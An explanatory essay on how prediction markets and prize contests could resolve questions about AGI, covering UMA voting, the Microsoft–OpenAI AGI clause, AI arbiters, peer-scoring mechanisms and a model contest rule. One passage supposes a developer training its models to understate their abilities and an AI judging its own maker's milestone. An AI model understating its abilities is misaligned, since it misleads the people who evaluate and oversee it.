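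The voters are mostly anonymous, and those with more tokens have more votes. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis from May 2026, which appears in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, or nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes.

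A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the *Journal* that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. The rules don't prevent people with a stake in the outcome from voting, though they may vote honestly or have too few tokens to affect the result. Polymarket points out that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts go to a vote, but a contract on AGI is more likely than most to do so.

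A large token holder can win a vote without holding a majority. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that in March 2025 one actor used 25 per cent of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. Under simple majority voting, someone with a quarter of the votes wins if just over a third of the remaining votes go the same way.

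UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, and says this pushes voters towards the correct outcome. That works if each voter expects the others to vote for the truth. A voter who is sure the answer is YES but expects most tokens to go to NO can expect to avoid the fine by voting NO. The fine therefore rewards voters for predicting the majority, and in a close case their predictions may depend on what a few large holders have written on Discord. Polymarket Guide reports that a small group of UMA members dominated these discussions until July 2025, when Polymarket called for a more open process.

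According to the guide, voters also consider the "spirit" of a market, meaning how a reasonable participant would have understood it at the start. For example, a bet on whether somebody ate a sandwich probably excludes hot dogs. Voters would struggle to apply this principle to AGI, because reasonable participants disagreed from the start about what the word meant.

AI markets are likely to face a problem raised by one recent dispute, in which an event happened before the deadline but was disclosed after it. The contract, which drew more than $60 million in trading, was on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Voters could choose YES because the sale had happened in time, NO because nobody had confirmed it in time, or "too early".

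Polymarket issued a statement stressing that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline, and the price of YES fell below one cent while the vote was still open. If voters treated an AI contract the same way, a system that a laboratory completed in December and revealed in January would miss a year-end deadline.

### A suit and a halftime show

Voters can also disagree when everybody has seen the same evidence. A Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit attracted more than $200 million in bets. According to *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the venture-capital firm a16z crypto, he appeared at a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit. The market first resolved YES, but UMA token holders disputed this and the final ruling was NO. The dispute was about what counts as a suit, so more photographs would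 not have settled it.

The dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance was similar, but two platforms ruled on it. Polymarket, which had over $10 million in trading, ruled YES. Kalshi, which had $47 million, did not count dancing without singing or playing an instrument under its rulebook, but the law firm Steptoe explains that it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi froze trading and used its discretion to settle at the last traded price, paying 74 cents per NO share and 26 cents per YES share.

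This made arbitrage between the two markets risky. A trader who had bought YES on Kalshi for 25 cents and NO on Polymarket for 70 cents would have paid 95 cents and received 26 cents. A trader with NO on Kalshi and YES on Polymarket would have received $1.74.

Settling at the last price spreads the losses but doesn't decide whether the event happened. A trader who had bought YES at 5 cents would have made 21 cents a share without any ruling that Cardi B had performed. The last price also reflects what traders expected Kalshi to rule, so it is not an independent estimate of the right answer. On an AGI contract, it might mostly reflect the opinions voiced most loudly since the launch.

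One Kalshi trader who had bet on YES complained to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for about $3,700. The commission distanced itself from the dispute and stressed that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks. Polymarket's second proposal round and token vote give users a form of appeal, but the large token holders who decide the vote may have bet on the result. An appeal is most useful when the second judge has no stake in the result and does not simply rely on the first judge's reasoning.

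### What a majority adds

Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the panel is right 89.6 per cent of the time, and its error rate is about half that of a single judge. Now suppose that half the time all three follow one shared judgement, which is also right 80 per cent of the time. The panel's accuracy becomes

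0.5 × 0.896 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.848

or 84.8 per cent. The shared judgement removes half of the benefit of having three judges. Adding more judges does not solve this:

| Number of judges | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if they share one judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 90% |

Three independent judges are more accurate than five who often copy each other. Even a thousand judges could not get above 90 per cent in the last column, because half the time they would be no more accurate than one judge.

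AI experts are likely to make many of the same judgements. In the first days after a launch, they read the same announcement and see the same scores. A panel that met in the week of GPT-6 Astra's launch, while the misleading comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores was spreading, could have been unanimous because none of its members had checked the harness. Many of the people who know frontier models best also work, or used to work, for a few companies. They may own shares in the same laboratory or be bound by the same confidentiality agreements.

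If two of three members always vote together, because they are colleagues or because a Metaculus question writer picked a like-minded expert, the third member never affects the result. The panel's accuracy is then 80 per cent, the same as a single judge's.

Shared mistakes also make unanimous rulings less reliable. If YES and NO are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous vote by three independent judges is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the judges share one judgement half the time, a unanimous vote is right only 86 per cent of the time. Outsiders who see three famous judges agree will probably assume a figure closer to 98 per cent.

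The 80 per cent figure is invented and may be too high for AGI. If a new kind of system misleads most experts, so that each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three independent judges is right only 35 per cent of the time. A majority improves on its members only when they are more likely to be right than wrong. Still, a panel that publishes its votes has one advantage over a single judge, because readers can see from a split vote that the case was close.

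### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had much more at stake in an AGI ruling than most prediction-market traders do. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, so somebody would have to decide when the technology stopped being pre-AGI.

In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's website gave the six directors of its nonprofit board the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences would not cover a system that the board ruled to be AGI. Three of the six directors, including Sam Altman, were OpenAI executives. With six members, the board could also have split evenly.

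The companies had added a second test when Microsoft invested $10 billion that year. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end if OpenAI's board found that the company had reached "Sufficient AGI". This meant AI capable of generating the maximum profits investors were entitled to, which was $92 billion for Microsoft at the time. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that the total for OpenAI's earliest investors was about $100 billion.

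The board only had to find that the AI *could* earn the money, not that it had. An accountant could check past earnings, but this finding would have required a forecast of prices, competitors and customers. Microsoft had some protection, because it had to approve the method.

The board's power over the original test worried Microsoft more. Fortune (2025) describes that power as a possible way to pressure Microsoft, which reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Microsoft could have sued, but Futurism notes that this might have led to a long legal battle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies' own claims of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

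On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that OpenAI no longer had the final say on whether it had reached AGI. An "independent expert panel" would instead verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived, so less depended on the AGI ruling than before.

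The announcement did not say who would choose the experts, how many there would be or what evidence they would need. The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could reject a false declaration, but if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it, Microsoft had no announced way to ask the panel to rule. A verified declaration would have ended the revenue share, so OpenAI had a reason to make one, and the panel's main job was presumably to stop it from doing so too soon.

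In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

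The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are probably right, because none of the announced terms depends on AGI any more, but the announcement only summarizes the contract.

The panel had existed on paper for six months, with no public sign that it ever ruled on anything. Both companies had good lawyers and far better access to OpenAI's systems than any forecaster, but they still chose fixed dates and a cap on payments over a ruling on AGI. People forecasting when AGI will arrive can't replace the ruling with a fixed date, because the date is what they are trying to predict.

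## Settling questions with AI models or with other forecasts

A disputed Polymarket contract takes days to resolve, and a panel of experts can take months. An AI model can search the web and apply a question's criteria in minutes. Other methods skip the ruling and score each forecast against other people's forecasts. Researchers have had fairly good results with both approaches on ordinary questions, but questions about AGI are much harder to settle.

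### AI arbiters on ordinary questions

Bosse and colleagues describe a FutureSearch system that both writes questions and resolves them. AI agents with web access drafted the questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. The system kept a question only if other agents rated its quality and clarity "great" and thought an AI agent could very certainly resolve it. The agents finished writing in early October 2025, and every question was due to resolve by the end of that year.

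In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each of the 1,499 questions. They disagreed on 131, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 settled those. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found that the system had answered two wrongly and failed to annul two others. Bosse and colleagues therefore estimate its accuracy at about 95 per cent, with an error rate between 1.6 and 9.8 per cent.

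Their 4 per cent annulment rate comes from the same sample, and is why they call about 96 per cent of the questions unambiguous. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected a larger share, 12 (8 per cent), as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets at face value, and would not have annulled any questions. They also had trouble with obscure events that might not have happened. For example, they got a question wrong about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. They treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had changed.

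Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models resolve questions better together than alone, using 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed after April 2025. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, read the same packet of up to ten web sources for each question and had to answer YES or NO. Kota counted an answer as correct if it matched Kalshi's ruling.

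The best single model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4 per cent. An arbiter that always answered NO would have scored 59 per cent. If the three models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have reached about 91 per cent, but the models often failed on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 per cent of the time.

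| Majority vote | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree, with high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All three agree, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota suggests settling only the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. That would help, but agreement alone is not a reliable sign of a correct answer, because more than half of the majority's mistakes (about 114 of 203) were unanimous. One question was whether a budget bill that cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, would become law. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that the bill had been signed, so all three models answered NO, whereas Kalshi had ruled YES.

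In another version of the test, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which doesn't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models' first answers must already have been less accurate than in the voting test, perhaps because the prompts were different.

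### Why "has AGI arrived?" is harder

FutureSearch's filters would probably have removed "Has AGI arrived?" before any agent tried to resolve it. The 95 per cent accuracy therefore applies only to questions that other AI agents had judged easy to resolve. Most were about regulation, politics, markets, wars and court cases, and none of the 12 topic groups was about AI. Kota's questions were not filtered this way, and accuracy ranged from 93 per cent on sports to 58 per cent on companies. It was 60 per cent on science and technology, which had only ten questions. Kota's models were also weaker and had less evidence, so the filter is only one possible reason for the gap in accuracy between the two studies.

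Both studies also needed a correct answer to compare with the AI's. A person can check whether the International Monetary Fund approved a loan payment, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so measuring an AI arbiter's accuracy would mean measuring its agreement with whichever expert the researchers had chosen.

FutureSearch prompts its agents to be "extremely literal" about the criteria. That makes sense for a question about a sanctions list, but on Metaculus' older AGI question it could mean waiting indefinitely for somebody to run the *Montezuma's Revenge* test, no matter what AI could do by then.

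A good track record would also be weak evidence that an arbiter is reliable. An arbiter that answered NO to "Did AGI arrive this year?" every year would have a perfect record until the year AGI arrived, and would then be wrong when the ruling mattered most.

Using a model to judge its own maker's milestone also creates a conflict of interest. If an OpenAI model decides whether OpenAI has built AGI, the company has trained the judge, can retrain it before the ruling and may profit from the answer. The bias could go either way, since a company might train its models to understate their abilities. Neither Bosse and colleagues nor Kota tested for this. Adding models from rival companies would reduce the bias, but they could still make the same mistakes, as Kota's three models did.

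### AI judges of AI milestones

An AI model manages Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a small market on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind will announce AGI before 2027. Traders type commands to suggest new options, ask what an option means or request a ruling. The market's description doesn't name the model, so traders can't tell whether one of those four companies made it.

When a trader asked what counted as announcing AGI, the AI replied that the company must make an official statement through its own channels. This is useful because it would probably exclude remarks like Greg Brockman's at a press briefing. But the AI let each company define AGI. It suggested that Anthropic's definition might involve high "Autonomous Scaling Levels (ASL)". ASL actually stands for AI Safety Level, and the levels describe the safeguards a model needs, not how generally intelligent it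 is.

The same trader asked which "major powers" would have to sign a treaty restricting AI research. The AI listed eight countries and said that any two would be enough, but then rewrote the option's title to require at least the United States and China. This clarification introduced a contradiction, because a treaty between Britain and France would satisfy the explanation but not the title. A human creator could make the same mistake.

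People can also use AI models as advisers and make the final decision themselves. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster scored ten predictions about AI with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The forecaster had given five of the predictions about an 80 per cent chance of coming true by the end of 2026, and the other five about 20 per cent. By mid-August, several were hard to score:

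- **A child's birthday party.** Fable's verdict was that an AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it. Sol's was that this had probably not happened. The forecaster leaned towards Sol but called the result unclear.
- **A coherent four-minute film.** Fable at first counted this as achieved. When the forecaster asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.
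- **A paper good enough for a top mathematics journal.** AI had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people doubted that it could write the paper. The forecaster called this ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit".

The forecast for the birthday party was 80 per cent, so its Brier score would be 0.04 if the answer was YES and 0.64 if it was NO. Choosing Fable's judgement over Sol's would have made the forecaster look much better. On a prediction about video games, part of the evidence was that Fable itself had finished a *Pokémon* game, so Fable was helping to judge its own achievement. This overlap did little harm, because the result was public and the forecaster made the decision. It would matter more if the evidence were in Anthropic's private records.

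### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

A Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome, and some questions may never have one that people accept. Several methods use other people's answers instead. Their designers often call these methods "truthful", but *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) explains that this usually means only that honesty is a person's best strategy if everybody else is honest.

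Recursive forecasting, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, still needs an outcome at the end. It is meant for AI models that respond only to rewards they will receive soon. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* gives the example of an election on 7 November. On 7 August the model predicts the answer it will give on 7 September, when it will be asked to predict its own October forecast. In October it predicts the winner. The developer scores each answer against the next one, and the last against the election result.

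Without that result, the model could give any answer as long as it stayed consistent. For AGI, the method provides earlier scores, but an arbiter would still have to make the final ruling. A bias can also build up along the chain. If every forecast is 2 points more optimistic than the one it predicts, the first of ten will be 20 points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, because each forecast would visibly miss the next.

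In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to score forecasts without using the outcome. They would divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions that nobody can score objectively.

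Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, all repeat 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and say 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if at least one person will do the modelling and the others know it, and if everyone who does the modelling expects to reach the same result.

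Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that resolved within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to Brier scoring, reciprocal scoring against a panel of proven forecasters, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a secondary measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But the panel was more accurate than any of the three groups, so matching it meant getting close to the truth, and no panel has a comparable record on AGI.

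Reciprocal scoring also encourages people to ignore private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But if the fact is a laboratory's secret and each has a 0.1 per cent chance, that figure rises to 95 per cent. An employee who knew that the laboratory had reached a milestone would therefore expect to score best by forecasting as if it had not.

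Prelec's Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that people expect 25 per cent of the group to choose, but 50 per cent do. If the question were whether AGI had arrived and that answer was YES, the answer part of the score would be

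ln(0.50 / 0.25) ≈ 0.69 for YES

ln(0.50 / 0.75) ≈ −0.41 for NO

Honesty is the best strategy because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. This holds only for a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and are otherwise honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that honesty is not always the best strategy in a group of three, the size of the committee in Metaculus' question. A person who predicts that nobody will give an answer also risks an unlimited loss.

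### A self-resolving market in numbers

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in place of an outcome. People forecast one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each one, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that is 5 per cent, it will take 20 forecasts on average. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everybody else is paid for moving the forecast closer to the final one:

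payment = *r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

Here *q*₀ is the previous forecast, *q* is the person's own and *r* is the final one. Suppose the market puts the chance that AGI arrived in 2027 at 20 per cent, and Hana raises it to 40. If the market closes at 60 per cent, she receives

0.6 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ 0.30

If it closes at 10 per cent, she loses 0.19. She would have received nothing for repeating the previous forecast, so copying is rewarded less here than it can be under reciprocal scoring.

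Hana's best report is the final forecast she expects on average. This will be her honest estimate if later forecasters take account of what she knows and add enough evidence of their own. She might be tempted to exaggerate in order to pull them towards her, but with enough new evidence her influence becomes too small for this to pay. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium if:

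- everybody is rational and indifferent to risk, and knows that the others are too
- they share the same starting beliefs about the question and the evidence
- different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so that people can work out what earlier forecasters knew
- once the true answer is given, one person's evidence says nothing further about another's
- everybody has some useful evidence, but nobody has proof

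An ordinary market that settles at its own closing price lacks these safeguards. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long, and its prices correctly predicted about 75 per cent of the results. But the traders had expected the market to settle on those results, so this doesn't show that they would have been as accurate if they had known it would settle at its own price.

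### How a shared mistake survives

Forecasters of AGI often read the same announcements, so their evidence is not independent. Suppose a misleading benchmark comparison, like the one that spread after GPT-6 Astra's launch, has pushed the market to 80 per cent, and it will close at 90. Hana has checked the harness and thinks the chance is only 30 per cent. If she says so, she receives

0.9 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ −0.76

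If she says 90 per cent, she gains about 0.04. Her low forecast could in theory warn the people who come after her, but they see only a number and may take it for a mistake.

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who expects the other group to say 90 per cent does best to say 90 per cent herself, even if she disagrees. The Bayesian truth serum can reward dissenters, whether or not they are right, but only if there are more of them than people predicted. If 10 per cent of a panel says that AGI has not arrived, the answer part of their score is 0.69 when the panel expected 5 per cent to say so, and −1.10 when it expected 30 per cent.

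Recursive forecasting can correct the mistake at the last step if the arbiter has checked the harness. If the arbiter relied on the same misleading comparison, the final score will reward the forecasts that repeated it.

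## How to write a more reliable rule

Suppose an organiser offers $10,000 under this rule: "The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the date of the first self-improving AI, as the organiser later determines." "Self-improving" has at least five meanings, each with several possible dates, and the organiser can choose among them after reading the entries. The rule also has no provision for what happens if nothing qualifies or if the organiser disappears. The ten clauses below could replace it, though the figures in them are only examples.

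### The milestone and its date

> 1. The milestone is the first run in which an AI system trains a model better than itself. The system receives one written instruction and a fixed computing budget. No person makes a technical decision until the new model is finished, but people may pause or stop the run for safety. The new model must make at least a fifth fewer errors than the old one on a secret test of 1,000 problems, about half of which the old model gets wrong. It must also beat a control model by the same margin. The developer trains the control model by repeating its existing method on the same budget.

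This clause stops the organiser from choosing a definition later. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these events are months apart. "Self-improving" is at least as vague. Clause 1 defines it as AI building its successor, so a program that only edits its own prompts can't win.

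The control model stops an AI from passing by running the old method for longer, and the margin makes a lucky pass very unlikely. If the old model fails 500 problems, its successor can fail at most 400 to pass, and two equally good models would differ by that much in fewer than one test in 10,000. The permission to pause matters because without it a developer could improve its chances by switching off its safety monitoring.

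The contest also needs a new title. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check whether a headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. "First AI to train a better successor unaided" would pass this check, unlike "first self-improving AI".

Two related contests each change one part of the rule. In the easier one, people may make up to ten technical decisions during the run. In the harder one, the new model must then train its own successor under the same conditions.

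With a single threshold, a system that needs two small corrections from an engineer counts the same as no progress. Sister contests with easier and harder thresholds show the difference. Suppose forecasters put the chance of success by the end of 2030 at 60 per cent for the easier contest, 35 for the main one and 15 for the harder one. Any run that meets the main threshold also meets the easier one, so there is a 25 per cent chance that AI will need only a few human decisions by then but still miss the main threshold.

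When a concept is too vague for a single question, Metaculus recommends asking a set of specific ones. For the decline of the United States, it suggests asking about the country's GDP ranking, the dollar's status and the national debt. Somebody would still have to decide whether the answers together amount to decline, whereas the sister contests ask about the same ability at three levels.

> 3. The judges need a report from an independent evaluator who held the secret test, read the full record of the run and is free to publish the result. A developer's statement, a leak or press coverage can start an inquiry but cannot establish that the milestone was reached.

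Clause 3 prevents a false YES based on a confident announcement. It puts the strongest kind of evidence first and defines the role of the weaker kinds, so the judges don't have to work this out in the week of a launch.

> 4. The event date is the day (UTC) on which the developer or the evaluator first publishes a description of the run and the new model. The closest entry wins, and equally close entries share the prize.

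If a developer describes a run on 12 May and the evaluator confirms it in August, the milestone's date is 12 May. The judges can't change the winner by working slowly or by preferring the day the run ended. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, similarly dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's criteria, because the time of the official resolution depends on how long the oracle takes.

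A prize for the closest date can also reward entrants for naming a date they don't expect, and clause 4 doesn't fix this. If 90 entrants choose dates in 2028, another entrant who also expects 2028 may be more likely to win by naming an uncrowded month in 2027. An organiser who wants honest forecasts should ask for probabilities and score them.

> 5. The description must appear by 31 December 2030 and the evaluator's report by 30 June 2031. Otherwise the result is "not by the deadline", and the entrants who predicted that result share the prize. If no entrant predicted it, a named charity receives the prize. During 2030, the organiser must offer a test to every developer on a published list.

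If a developer announces a system in December, the six extra months give an evaluator time to confirm it in spring. The default will sometimes produce a false NO, for example if a laboratory keeps its system secret, but entrants know this when they choose a date.

The last sentence of the clause comes from a much older bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kapor wins if no computer has passed by then. The rules also provide for a final test session in 2029, so Kapor shouldn't win merely because nobody held a test.

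### The judges and their ruling

> 6. Three named judges decide by majority, and two named substitutes fill any vacancies in a fixed order. All five publish their employers, investments and any bets related to AI. None may enter the contest or trade in related markets.

Metaculus may choose a replacement if a member of a Resolution Council is unavailable. Naming substitutes at the start is safer because nobody can later pick one who favours a particular outcome. It also makes it more likely that enough judges remain. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out each year, the chance that all three judges on a panel are still available after four years is only 28 per cent. With two substitutes, the chance that at least three of the five are available is 77 per cent.

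Kurzweil and Kapor chose a different kind of panel. Each man or his designee is a member, and those two choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses the third. It would also appoint a stand-in for either man, seeking the person who best represents his views. This suits a bet between two people, but a contest with hundreds of entrants has no two sides to represent, so all of its judges should be neutral.

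> 7. A clerk keeps the entries. The judges receive only the rule, the log of clarifications and a file of evidence. They must not look at entries or market prices until each has signed a written opinion.

A judge who doesn't know that David wins if the date is June and Elif wins if it is September can't let that influence the choice of date. Hiding market prices matters because a judge who sees a price of 90 cents may assume that traders know something. If traders expect the judge to defer to the price, they can influence the ruling by pushing the price up. Having the three judges give their opinions separately keeps the first from persuading the other two before they have thought about the case.

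Researchers often use blinding for similar reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a second annotator checked 200 pairs of questions for ambiguity without seeing the first annotator's labels or the AI models' answers. The judges in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet will interview three people and a computer by text without knowing which is which.

Blinding will be less complete in a contest about AI. Newspapers report market odds, and judges will know what some of their colleagues have predicted. Blinding also doesn't reduce hindsight bias, because the judges still know how AI developed after the contest opened.

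> 8. Anyone may ask, through the clerk, what the rule means. A public log shows each answer and its date. An answer applies only to entries made after it. Earlier entrants have 30 days to accept it and revise their entries, or they may keep the original text.

Suppose an entrant asks whether restarting a run after a power cut counts as a technical decision, and the judges answer that it doesn't, provided the run resumes from the latest saved copy. Without clause 8, that answer could quietly change the event date for people who had read the rule more strictly. Metaculus weighs the same risk when it considers clarifying an open question. Its administrators are most willing to clarify when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without changing the meaning much.

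Clause 8 is harder to apply in a market, because all YES shares must pay the same amount. The exchange would have to close the old market and open another with the new text. Traders also have a reason not to ask about an ambiguity they spot because, as one Manifold user points out, somebody else may trade on the answer first. Pausing trading for a day after each answer would reduce that problem.

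> 9. The judges publish a ruling within 60 days of receiving the evaluator's report, with their reasons and votes. Any entrant may appeal once, within 30 days. A separate panel, also named in advance, studies the evidence before it reads the first ruling. Its decision is final, and the organiser pays nobody until then.

Written reasons let entrants see whether the judges misread a clause or missed a document. Metaculus can correct a ruling whenever it finds a mistake, which works well for scores. An organiser can't easily recover $10,000 from a winner two years later, so a cash prize needs a deadline for changing the winner. If better evidence appears after that, the organiser can publish a corrected date for the milestone without reassigning the prize.

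### A borderline case

In November 2030, a power cut stops a run that otherwise meets every condition. The latest saved copy is damaged, so an engineer picks one of two older copies and restarts. The log covers only restarts from the latest copy. In the main contest, the judges must therefore decide whether the engineer made a technical decision. The run counts in the easier sister contest either way.

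Suppose there is also a yes-or-no market with the same criteria. Ines bought 100 YES shares at 40 cents, and Jonas bought 100 NO shares at 60 cents. Karim had bought 100 YES shares at 20 cents and sold them at 40. The table shows each person's profit or loss.

| Ruling | Ines | Jonas | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | +$60 | −$60 | +$20 |
| 75% YES | +$35 | −$35 | +$20 |
| Annulled | $0 | $0 | $0 |
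| NO | −$40 | +$40 | +$20 |

Annulment spares Ines and Jonas a loss over unclear wording, but it cancels Karim's profit. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, dreev, the moderator who took over RemNi's AGI markets, argues that people will also put less effort into forecasts if they expect annulment.

A dishonest creator can also exploit the option to annul a vague question. In dreev's example, the creator asks whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. The creator collects if aliens come, and otherwise complains that "aliens" was never defined and suggests refunding everyone. Traders can similarly bet on the more profitable reading of a vague question and demand annulment if they lose. Metaculus discourages this by requiring stronger evidence for complaints about unclear wording if nobody raised them while the question was open.

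Dreev's rule of thumb is that annulment may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way the question turned out. A short calculation shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a milestone has a 30 per cent chance of occurring. If it occurs, the judges always rule YES. If it doesn't, they rule NO half the time and annul the question half the time. Annulled questions don't count, so the best forecast is

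0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 0.46

or 46 per cent. If the judges never dared to rule NO, the best forecast would be 100 per cent, however unlikely the milestone was. Metaculus warns against questions of this kind, where the only realistic results are YES and annulment.

A partial ruling suits an event that happened in part. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a Polymarket contract on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title, but the contract could have only one winner. Paying 50 cents a share on each player would have been fairer. A partial ruling also lowers the stakes of a dispute. If one judge says 70 per cent and another says 80, they disagree over 10 cents a share instead of a dollar.

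However, "75% YES" can mean that the run met three-quarters of the milestone or that the judges are 75 per cent sure it met all of it. In the second case, they should look for more evidence. Partial rulings also make prices harder to interpret, because a price of 75 cents could reflect a 75 per cent chance of a full YES or a near-certain ruling of 75% YES. In a contest about dates, the organiser would have to split the prize, perhaps giving $7,500 to the entry closest to the run's date and $2,500 to those who had predicted "not by the deadline".

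Forcing a YES or NO keeps the forecast's meaning simple and makes it hard for anyone to avoid an answer. But it also means that one engineer's choice between two files moves $100 between Ines and Jonas. A forced answer works best when the text favours one side, even slightly. In the comments on *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay about resolving forecasts, its author suggests that intent should decide when the wording is ambiguous but should not override clear wording. The last clause uses that idea.

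> 10. The judges follow the wording if it is clear. If it isn't, they choose the reading that best fits the contest's purpose, which is to determine when the first AI appears that can do its developers' technical work. They may split the result only if they know all the facts and the run met only part of the milestone. They may annul only for a reason on a published list, and each reason must be about equally likely whether or not the milestone has occurred.

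Under clause 10, the engineer's choice probably leads to a NO in the main contest. Deciding which saved copy to trust is part of a developer's technical work, and the run already counts in the easier contest.

### Testing the draft

Before opening the contest, the organiser can give the draft to two people who didn't write it and ask each to rule on the same 20 cases. Some can come from 2026, such as OpenAI's research intern. Almost every past case will be a NO under clause 1, so the organiser will have to invent most of the YES cases, as well as some close to the line. Suppose these are the results:

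| | Judge B rules YES | Judge B rules NO |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A rules YES | 8 | 2 |
| Judge A rules NO | 2 | 8 |

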